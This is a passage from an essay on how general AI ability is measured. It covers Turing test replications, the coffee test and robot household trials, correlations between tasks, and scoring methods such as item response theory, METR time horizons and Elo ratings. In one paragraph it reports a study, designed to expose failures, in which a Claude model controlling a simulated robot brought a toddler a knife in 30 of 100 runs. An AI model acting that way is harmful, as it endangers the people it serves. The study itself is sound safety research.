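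*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite result. The researchers object that earlier experimenters imposed time limits and pass marks that Turing never set, so they followed his instructions as closely as they could. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they put the judge and the contestants in separate rooms, allowed each person to take part only once, and let the judge decide when to stop. Because Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines, they excluded computer scientists and philosophers from the games that involved a computer.

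They also ran Turing's original game between a man and a woman, which most experimenters skip. There were 37 games of each kind. Judges correctly identified the computer, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of its games. They correctly identified the man and the woman in only 16. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two results, but the abstract and the statistics agree on which is which.)

This makes it possible to apply Turing's own scoring rule. Men fooled the judges in 21 of 37 games, so the machine's pass mark was 57 per cent. GPT-4-Turbo scored 3 per cent, failing by that rule and by every other proposed threshold. The pass mark has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way because it is based on only 37 games.

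Temtsin and colleagues suggest that models may have passed in other studies because of short time limits, but their own data only weakly support this. Game length had no significant effect on whether the judge was right, and games with a computer lasted 14 minutes on average, about the same as the long games in which Jones and Bergen's judges did no better than chance.

The model and its prompt are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and the experimenters chose it partly because it was cheaper than GPT-4. They told it to pose as a student at their university and make frequent grammatical mistakes, but also to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences. Jones and Bergen's character used slang. The judges in New Zealand may also have been more careful, since they were supervised and had practised with the software. The experiment is strong evidence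 that GPT-4-Turbo failed with this prompt, but with so many differences, we can't conclude much from it about language models in general.

Temtsin and colleagues describe a smaller experiment with a similar result. Judges identified ChatGPT-4 as the machine in nine of ten seven-minute games. This experiment also tested an older model, and their description doesn't make clear whether the judge held the two conversations at the same time.

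### The same model in an easy and a hard test

Rahimov and colleagues tested the same model in two versions of the Turing test. In the simple version, a person chatted for two minutes with one partner, then said whether that partner was human. In the enhanced version, the judge had five minutes and chatted with a human and the machine at once. The judge and the human contestant also received separate instructions, had to pass a short quiz on them, and could double their 50-cent pay if the judge was right. The researchers ran each version with and without a prompt that told the model to act like a person with emotions, sarcasm and occasional typos.

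| Prompt | Simple test: judges correct | Enhanced test: judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| No human-like character | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Human-like character | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

With the human-like prompt, the model fooled most judges in the simple test but only 29 per cent in the enhanced one, so the same model could pass or fail depending on the rules. The prompt raised the share of judges fooled by more than 20 percentage points in both versions, which agrees with Jones and Bergen's finding on a very different model.

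The comparison is flawed, though, because the partner in the simple test was always the machine, which participants didn't know. Anyone who judged every partner to be a machine would have scored 100 per cent, so the 44 per cent score reflects participants' suspicion as well as their skill. The enhanced test also added a second chat, extra time and money all at once, so it can't show which of them made the difference.

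The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which is very small by current standards. A stronger model might well pass the enhanced test. GPT-4.5 won most of Jones and Bergen's three-party games, which already had two of the enhanced test's main features, the second chat and the five-minute limit.

### The Finnish test

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. It is the newest model with a published result in a three-party text test. The researchers expected it to fail because models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish is very different from the formal written language. They preregistered the prediction that judges would do better than chance.

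Thirty-six people completed the test in May 2026, each acting as a judge in one game and a respondent in another. The judge sent the same question to a human and the model, saw both answers together, and said which they thought was human before asking the next question. Judges had to do this at least three times before giving a final verdict. There was no time limit, and games took 30 to 100 minutes.

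The researchers described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest the persona prompt. It proposed a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes short, imperfect messages, sometimes forgets things, and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. This weakens Bergen's point that models struggle to work out what looks human, because ChatGPT 5.2 could do it when asked, at least as a separate task before the game. The researchers added one instruction themselves, to match the length of the human's answer, and they acknowledge that this may have helped.

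In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong, and 3 were so unsure that the researchers counted them as undecided. The model passed because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which was the rule for passing. The 178 interim judgements also split almost evenly, with 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided.

This is a null result from a small sample, and the test did not include ELIZA to check whether the judges could identify a weaker machine. Excluding undecided judges, the margin of error is about plus or minus 17 percentage points, so judges with a true accuracy of two in three could have produced these figures.

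But the judges' explanations show that they often took colloquial language as a sign of a human, rather than simply guessing. One judge compared two pieces of advice to a ten-year-old self and chose the one with a missing comma and a casual verb form as the human's. Judges gave colloquial language as a reason in 23 of their judgements, and they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6, so it was more often a sign of the machine. They did better when they looked for a personal history and tastes, or tested the known weaknesses of language models. The same model might therefore get a different result from judges who had learned to ignore colloquial language.

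The Finnish test also makes it harder to attribute earlier passes to short time limits. Its judges had no time limit, as in New Zealand, and a newer model with a more casual persona still passed.

### Other formats and newer models

Some researchers have moved away from Turing's arrangement. Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people and 19 language models into group chats of four, without telling anyone how many humans were present. After three minutes, everyone, including the models, had to name the humans. People still sometimes mistook models for humans, but there were too few groups to conclude much about any one model. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 37 AI systems. Conversation was one of six tasks, which also included captioning images and naming the first word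 that comes to mind.

There seems to be no published three-party test of the leading models from the second half of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The closest thing is a test that the American company Tavus ran on its own new video model, Griffin-Lite. Of the 54 people who made one-minute video calls to it, 26, or 48 per cent, thought they were talking to a real person. Tavus's previous system had fooled 2.4 per cent. Tavus calls the result the first pass of a "video Turing test", according to *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 上观新闻.

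The improvement is large, and a convincing face and voice are harder to produce than text. But when a judge speaks to only one partner, the machine's score should be compared with how often the same judges would accept a real human on a one-minute call, not with 50 per cent. In the two-party text test of GPT-4, judges accepted real humans 67 per cent of the time, so a machine that scored 48 per cent would have fallen well short.

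## Can success at one task show general ability?

A model that fooled every judge in every Turing test would still have succeeded at only one task, holding a convincing conversation. To count that as general intelligence, we need Dennett's quick-probe assumption that passing the test requires many other abilities. The coffee test relies on the same assumption about making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

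Critics deny that success at any single task can show general ability. McPherson argues that general intelligence requires adapting to situations nobody foresaw, which a test of one known task doesn't include. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who thinks the word "general" in AGI probably means that "there will never be a single test" for it.

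Defenders reply that some tasks require almost every other ability. Wozniak made this argument about making coffee. In an interview that Charcoal Design quotes, he said the steps take a person 10 or 20 years to learn. They include walking to a house, opening the door properly, taking a wrong turn and going back, finding the kitchen, and recognising something that might be a coffee machine. He thought nobody could program all this, so a machine would have to learn it by watching people.

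Charcoal Design objects that how people acquire an ability is separate from what a task requires. Children take a year or more to learn to walk, but a robot can walk from the day it leaves the factory. Garry Kasparov spent his life learning chess, and Deep Blue beat him because its programmers had done the learning for it. The logic is sound, although Wozniak turned out to be closer to the truth about how robots would acquire abilities. Most robots now working in kitchens learned from recordings of people doing the job or steering a robot through it.

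The defenders' claim is the bolder one, because a single machine that made the coffee and could do little else would refute it.

### What the coffee test leaves open

The test often appears in a one-line version. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* mentions only a stranger's home and a pot of coffee. Adams and colleagues give longer rules that specify who lives in the home and what help the robot may have, but not how to choose the kitchens, how many attempts the robot gets, or how much its builders may train it beforehand.

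The choice of kitchen matters because a robot that can make coffee only with a pod machine has shown much less ability to adapt than one that can also find and use a stovetop pot.

The number of attempts can decide the result. Suppose a robot succeeds in 56 per cent of unfamiliar homes, a rate that one robot has achieved on other chores. If it is equally likely to succeed in every home, its chances of passing the test are as follows.

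| Rule for passing | Chance that the robot passes |
|---|---|
| Succeed in one home, with one attempt | 56% |
| Succeed in at least one home out of three | 91% |
| Succeed in at least eight homes out of ten | 11% |
| Succeed in all ten homes | 0.3% |

Prior training affects what a pass means. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to help train humanoid robots. In the coffee test, a robot with months of such training would be doing a familiar task, even if the room was unfamiliar.

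One attempt to tighten the wording, Mantic's forecasting question *Will a human be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's "The Coffee Test" before 2040?*, requires the robot to adjust to whatever equipment it finds and to finish within 20 minutes. The time limit makes the test clearer, but it also makes the result depend on the robot's speed as well as its intelligence. Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI, that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. If a person needs five minutes to make the coffee, a robot at the slow end of that range would take 50 minutes and fail, however well it coped with the kitchen.

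### What robots have done in real homes

Making coffee with fixed equipment in a fixed place is weak evidence of adaptability, so trials that include something new are more informative. In 2025, researchers in Edinburgh built a robotic arm that follows spoken or written instructions and searches a kitchen for a mug. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025), it can work out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms. It then mixes coffee from a jar with water from a kettle, and copes if somebody bumps the mug.

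The arm does adapt when it opens the drawers. But the university's announcement gives no success rate. The arm also mixes the coffee in a set ratio, whereas the robot in the full coffee test has to find out how the householder likes it.

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco robotics company, has come closer to a general household robot. *π0.7*, a paper by its researchers Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes one model that can control several kinds of robot. The model can reliably use an espresso machine without extra training for that task, and can follow instructions in kitchens it has never seen. Espresso machines may not have been new to it, however, because its general training included recordings of earlier robots, some of which had practised particular tasks.

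A person could coach the robot in words through each step of a new task, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. The researchers could then use the coaching to train the model to give itself the instructions. The coffee test has another gap, then, because it would allow such coaching. Adams and colleagues forbid physical help but let the robot ask questions, so a patient householder could do most of the planning without breaking the rules.

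Physical Intelligence has also shown how quickly robots can learn set chores. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges, including using a key and spreading peanut butter. He expected the hardest to take a year or more, but the company completed 11 of the 15 within about three months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explains that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and engineers train a model on the recordings. He warns that the result might not work with a different table, lighting or sock.

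Rivière and Denain put the robot's average success rate on these challenges at around 52 per cent. One failure was due to hardware, not intelligence. Harvey (2025) points out in *The Robot Olympics Are Here* that the robot's gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve, so no amount of planning would have helped.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) also describes the biggest challenge in robotics as doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects, rather than dexterity. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain looked for evidence that robots could do this in six kinds of housework and found reasonable evidence for only two, folding laundry and tidying. They put cooking simple meals in their lowest category, "early research stage". No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, and none had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations. They didn't assess making coffee.

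Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, gives an even worse figure from Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the field. But a failure rate for household tasks depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose, as the next large trial showed.

In September 2026 the robotics company Figure tested its new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that the robot had never been in. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), posted four hours of footage with the announcement. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

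腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, another Chinese report, explains that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task. Figure gave no partial credit, and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in even once for safety. It also checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training data for those chores. But Figure had already trained the robot to do all three chores in other places.

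Figure's comparison with a second model is good evidence for the defenders. The second model had the same design and the same training on the three chores, but had not first learned from Index, Figure's huge collection of recordings of people going about their lives. It succeeded only 9 per cent of the time. No task in the trial made up more than 1.9 per cent of Index, so most of the gain probably came from experience of other activities. Success in an unfamiliar home therefore seems to depend on breadth of some kind. But the comparison doesn't show that the robot could do a fourth chore without more training, let alone follow a story or plan a holiday.

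Later results cover other parts of the coffee test. Apple's researchers trained a robot in 1,000 computer-generated homes, then tested it in real rooms it hadn't seen. The Polish report *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (Spider's Web, 2026) gives a success rate of 91 per cent in 360 trials. The robot could walk to a named object, sit on a chair and squeeze sideways through a half-open door, but the trials did not involve making drinks.

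In December, a Tau Robotics robot cooked its founder a burger and tidied up afterwards. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the video of this is one continuous take, sped up to four times normal speed. A single take rules out cutting between attempts, but it doesn't show how many earlier attempts failed.

Nobody seems to have passed the coffee test under Adams and colleagues' full rules, or even published a serious attempt. Different robots can now navigate an unfamiliar home, open unfamiliar drawers, work an espresso machine and finish a whole chore in a new house. To pass, one robot would have to do all of this in a single visit and also talk to the householder. That no longer looks far off, especially as companies have begun to sell robot housework. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reports on a San Francisco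 company that offers humanoid cleaning in people's homes, so ordinary householders are already deciding whether a robot's work is good enough.

### Tasks that needed less than people thought

If a robot passes soon, the history of computer chess suggests caution about what the pass would mean. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it couldn't play draughts.

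Winograd's sentences about the committee and the parade permit have a similar history. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with a set of such sentences, because working out who "they" are seems to take common sense. By 2019, researchers had trained a language model on about 40,000 similar sentences, and it got about 90 per cent of the original kind right. The model was specialised for this task and couldn't hold a conversation.

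Defenders of the tests can fairly say that chess and Winograd sentences are much narrower tasks than holding a conversation or making coffee. Chess has fixed rules, and a Winograd sentence has only two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time. It is harder to prepare a system for a judge who can change the subject or a home with an unfamiliar coffee pot.

Holson's challenges are a better comparison, because they involve real objects in real rooms. He chose them to push roboticists beyond machines that rely on cameras and have no sense of touch. He thought that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a robot to feel how hard it was pushing. Holson is an expert and had thought carefully about which abilities the tasks required, but within months Physical Intelligence's robots, which have no force sensors, proved him wrong. His explanation is that a camera near the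 gripper shows the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the model learns to judge the force from that.

McPherson warns that other tasks that now seem to require general intelligence may also be "downgraded" later. It would be unfair to downgrade every task as soon as a machine can do it, because then no machine could ever count as generally intelligent. To avoid this, critics would have to say before a robot passes what else it should be able to do.

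### What correlations between tasks show

If systems that do well at one task nearly always do well at others, a single result helps predict the rest. This pattern among people is the basis for Spearman's general factor, and AI systems show it too. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* explains that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, which allows the institute to combine them into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

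The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test made up of several tasks:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Here *k* is the number of tasks, *r̄* is the average correlation between pairs of tasks, and *ρ* is the reliability of the combined score. Reliability is the correlation we would expect between the total score on these tasks and the total score on the same number of other, similar tasks.

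If the average correlation between tasks is 0.3, the reliability with one task is 0.30. With ten tasks, it is (10 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 3 ÷ 3.7, which is about 0.81. The table also shows the reliability when the tasks are much more closely related.

| Number of tasks | Reliability if the average correlation is 0.3 | Reliability if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
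| 5 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Suppose a machine beats about 98 per cent of others at one task. If the correlation between scores on different tasks is 0.3 and scores follow a bell curve, our best guess is that it would beat only about 73 per cent of them at another. If instead its total score on ten tasks beat about 98 per cent of the others, we would expect its total on ten more to beat about 95 per cent.

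Repeating the same task doesn't help in the same way. If a robot makes coffee in 100 homes, we can estimate precisely how well it makes coffee, but *k* is still 1.

The right-hand column seems to support the defenders. If AI benchmarks are that closely related, one is a fairly good guide to the others. But the correlations may come from the way companies build models. Most leading models learn from similar text by similar methods, and newer ones usually use more computing power, so they tend to improve at everything together. Height and vocabulary are correlated in the same way among children of all ages, because older children are taller and know more words, but height is a poor guide to vocabulary among eight-year-olds.

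A company that trains a robot specially for the coffee test would break the pattern linking success at one task to general ability. Epoch AI uses "benchmaxxing" for an extreme version of this, in which developers push up benchmark scores while their models lag at the abilities the benchmarks are meant to measure. A correlation among systems that nobody built for a particular test is weak evidence about a system built to pass it.

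A high correlation between scores on two tasks also doesn't measure how good the systems are at either task. Three models could score 90, 95 and 99 per cent in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 per cent at running a household. The correlation would be almost perfect, because the household scores rise with the mathematics scores, even though all three models are very bad at running a household.

### How uneven current systems are

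If a system is much better at some tasks than at others, whether it passes can depend on which task the judge chooses. Suppose an AI agent succeeds nine times in ten at monitoring experiments but only one time in five at writing the code for them. An outsider might well call both technical work. A judge who happened to choose monitoring would probably pass the agent, while one who chose coding would probably fail it.

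In September 2026, the AGI Society tried to consider many tests together by comparing GPT-6 Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. It also scored nearly the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up. We can't conclude from these percentages alone that Astra is better at mathematics than at office software, because the tests differ in difficulty. But someone who saw only the FrontierMath score would have expected a much higher score on AutomationBench.

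The comparison is also missing a lot of evidence. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, the AGI Society could only point to results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed. One system also shouldn't get credit for another's work. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of the claims that AGI had arrived. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check.

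Learning from experience may be another weak point, which matters especially because Voss's definition of general intelligence depends on it. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game that models struggled to get better at by playing. Newer models may do better, since two months later Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games well.

A model's good answers in conversation are weak evidence that it would behave well in a kitchen, where the coffee test takes place. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then through the controls of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought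 a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these results are not estimates of how often robots would do this in real homes.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also cite evidence in the other direction, from studies in which Astra, a general-purpose model, beat leading models built specially for robots at handling objects. The defenders would expect this kind of transfer, although here the general training came first and led to success at a particular task. The coffee test relies on the reverse inference, from success to general ability, and a specialised robot could have succeeded without that ability.

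A LessWrong user called Phil separated the thinking from the physical handling by acting as Claude's body. He offered to go wherever Claude said and take photographs on request. When Claude asked which way the kitchen was, Phil told it to work that out for itself. A model that got coffee this way would have shown that it could explore a home and plan, but not that it could handle objects. A robot that followed a householder's step-by-step instructions would have shown that it could handle objects, but little ability to explore or plan. Both would pass if the test were worded loosely enough.

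### How to find out

The two sides could settle the matter for the coffee test by experiment. Somebody independent of the builders would choose 20 ordinary homes at random, and each robot would get one attempt in each home, with no remote control or coaching. The builders would publish what they had trained their robots on. Each robot that made acceptable coffee in most of the homes would then attempt other tasks that its builders had not known about.

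McPherson describes a proposal that would help with choosing tasks, the Piaget–MacGyver Room, which Bringsjord and John Licato put forward in 2012. The machine knows what the room contains but has to pass any test that somebody can construct from the contents. A kitchen would work well as the room. The householder might ask the machine to make tea, then to free a jammed drawer, then to explain why the milk had gone off. Rivière and Denain's standard for cooking could supply a test of learning, since they would expect a robot that can make one kind of sandwich to learn another from fewer than ten demonstrations.

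The experiment would have to include robots built only to pass the coffee test. If these robots also did well at the other tasks, that would be strong evidence for the defenders' claim that making coffee in an unfamiliar home needs broad ability. A robot that made excellent coffee everywhere but couldn't make tea would give the critics a counterexample.

If the tasks had an average correlation of 0.3 with one another, testers would need 21 other tasks to measure the robots' wider ability with a reliability of 0.9. They could then check how well the coffee test predicted results on this battery of tasks. If it predicted them well, later testers could use the coffee test instead of the battery, at least until builders started training robots to pass it.

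## What a pass/fail verdict loses compared with a score

If a robot passes a test by making coffee in most of 20 homes, a robot that succeeds in 11 and one that succeeds in all 20 both pass, and nobody can tell them apart from the verdicts alone. Similarly, if four machines take a Turing test with a pass threshold of a 50 per cent win rate, the verdicts show which machines reached the threshold but not how far above or below it each one scored.

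| Machine | Win rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | Fail |
| B | 48% | Fail |
| C | 52% | Pass |
| D | 95% | Pass |

The verdicts group B with A and C with D, although B and C are only four points apart and each is more than 35 points from its partner. The results may not even show C ahead of B. If their true win rates are 48 and 52 per cent and each plays 100 games, B will win at least half of its games about 38 per cent of the time, and C will win fewer than half about 31 per cent of the time. About one time in eight, B will pass and C will fail. LLaMa-3.1-405B also landed on both sides of 50 per cent in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, winning 45 per cent with students and 65 per cent with online workers.

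Organisers who publish the win rates as well as the verdicts lose no information, but problems arise when people repeat or act on the verdict alone, or when there was only one trial and so no rate to publish. McPherson allows that even then, observers can see gradual improvement for themselves.

### How much a threshold throws away

Replacing scores with pass/fail verdicts can make a correlation look weaker than it is. Suppose researchers want to know whether machines that do well in Turing tests also do well at other tasks. If Turing-test scores follow a bell curve and the researchers split them at the median into passes and fails, the correlation they find will be only about 80 per cent of its real size, so a correlation of 0.50 will look like 0.40.

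The split keeps about 64 per cent (2/π) of the information for estimating a correlation, unless the correlation is very strong. The researchers would therefore need verdicts on about 157 machines to learn as much as they could from scores on 100.

The median is the best place for the threshold. For any other, the share of information kept is

$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{p\,(1-p)}$$

Here *p* is the share of machines that pass, *z* is the threshold's distance from the average in standard deviations, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at that point.

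| Share of machines that pass | Information kept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 7% |

A test that hardly any machine can pass is of very little use for comparing machines. If every robot fails the coffee test, the verdicts can't show which robot is best, however much the robots differ.

### Progress that looks like a jump

All-or-nothing scoring can also misrepresent progress over time. In 2022, several researchers reported that large language models had "emergent abilities", which smaller models seemed to lack completely. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created many of these apparent jumps in ability.

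Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its errors are independent, its chance of getting credit is its chance of getting any one digit right, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The right-hand column alone shows almost no change while the model goes from 50 to 80 per cent, then a steep rise. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many symbols in each answer were wrong, the improvement with model size became smooth. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rated the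 right option highest.

Later work has partly supported this. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until they became good enough at predicting text, even when the scoring was gradual. Some jumps are therefore real. Multiple-choice results are further complicated because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one.

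Pass rates can still be quite predictable if researchers also track an underlying graded measure. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models to predict the scores of two larger ones. It first predicted the probability the larger models would assign to the right answers, then converted this into the percentage of questions answered correctly. The predictions were off by less than two percentage points on four tasks, and by an average of four points across all tasks.

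The coffee test is open to the same illusion. If making coffee in a strange home takes ten steps and a robot gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it will serve coffee in about one home in nine. An improved robot that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will succeed in six homes out of ten. The householders would see a useless robot turn into a fairly good one, while an observer who noted which step went wrong would see steady improvement. The householders' verdicts are accurate, because a robot that fails at any step serves no coffee, but they are a poor record of how close the first robot came to succeeding.

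### Turning verdicts into a scale

A single pass/fail verdict is very coarse, but combining many of them can produce a fine scale. Nilsson's employment test does this in the simplest way, by turning yes-or-no decisions about jobs into a percentage. However, ten easy passes raise that percentage as much as ten hard ones.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, takes account of difficulty. It places the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty on the same scale and gives the chance of a pass as

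$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the ability, *b* is the difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the task separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If *a* is 1, the chances are as follows.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|
| +2 | 88% |
| +1 | 73% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 27% |
| −2 | 12% |

Suppose five kitchens have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, from a pod machine on the counter to a stovetop pot at the back of a cupboard. A robot makes coffee in the three easiest and fails in the other two. The best estimate of its ability is the value of θ at which we would expect three passes. That value is about 0.6, because the robot's chances of passing in the five kitchens would then be 93, 83, 65, 40 and 20 per cent, which add up to about three passes. We can use this estimate to predict how the robot would do in a sixth kitchen, which we couldn't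 do from the verdicts alone.

Five verdicts give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 1.1 units. Testing in ten kitchens at each level of difficulty would reduce the standard error to about 0.35 units.

The pattern of passes is also informative. A robot that succeeded in the three hardest kitchens and failed in the two easiest would get the same estimate of 0.6, but that pattern would be so unlikely that testers should suspect its builders trained it on stovetop pots. To use this method, somebody has to work out how hard each task is by testing many robots or people, and a single θ makes sense only if the tasks draw on much the same ability.

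Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index along similar lines. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists index scores up to December 2025 on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5.1 scored 150.3 (confidence interval 148.8 to 152.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 (146.6 to 152.6). A pass threshold of 150 would pass GPT-5.1 and fail Claude Opus 4.5, even though their overlapping intervals don't establish that either model is more capable.

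Equal steps on such a scale may not represent equal gains in ability. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same gain in cleverness as going from 115 to 130. A score is therefore better evidence of which model is more capable than of how much more capable it is.

### Time horizons

METR uses a similar curve but measures difficulty in a familiar unit, the time a human expert needs. It gives an AI agent six attempts at each task, and software marks each attempt as a success or failure. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the human time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

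Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and each doubling of the task's length makes it one unit harder in the table above. The agent would succeed at 73 per cent of one-hour tasks, 27 per cent of four-hour tasks and 12 per cent of eight-hour tasks. It would probably pass a pass/fail test with a one-hour task and fail one with an eight-hour task, but the horizon predicts both results.

The table gives the horizons of some of the models METR has measured, including figures that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports.

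| Model | Date METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | about 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for that long, or that it can do anything a person can do in that time. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, which took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, rather than having an even chance at each. The horizon alone doesn't show this pattern, but it gives more information than a verdict would.

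The numbers also look more precise than they are. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 hours or about 28.

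Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to estimate how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 2 minutes and tasks that took 30 were about equally easy for the systems. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

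The scale is now too short to measure the most capable models, as ARC-AGI-1's became. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

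### Ratings and rounds

Many people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark. Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, uses this by showing visitors answers from two unnamed models and asking which they prefer. As Hernández-Orallo points out, the result of a match only compares the participants, but the Elo system from chess can turn many such results into numbers. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning is

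$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

This is the item response formula with an opponent in place of a task. A lead of 200 points gives a 76 per cent chance of winning.

Three-party Turing tests are matches of this kind, so we can rate the machines in them. If we give the human contestants in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games a rating of zero, GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 per cent gives it a rating of about +173, and ELIZA's 23 per cent gives it about −210. From these ratings we can predict that judges who had to choose between the two machines would pick GPT-4.5 as the human about 90 per cent of the time, although the two were never matched against each other. If we knew only that GPT-4.5 passed and ELIZA failed, we could predict which was more likely to win, but not how often.

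But the ratings would measure how human a machine seems, just as Chatbot Arena's measure what visitors like. Researchers can separately study how well such preferences indicate other abilities. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested ratings from human judges as one intermediate measure for predicting how well AI agents would do on benchmarks. Legg and Hutter describe an older proposal to rate AI systems against each other on many tasks. Its designers admitted that they didn't know how to choose the tasks or how much weight to give each.

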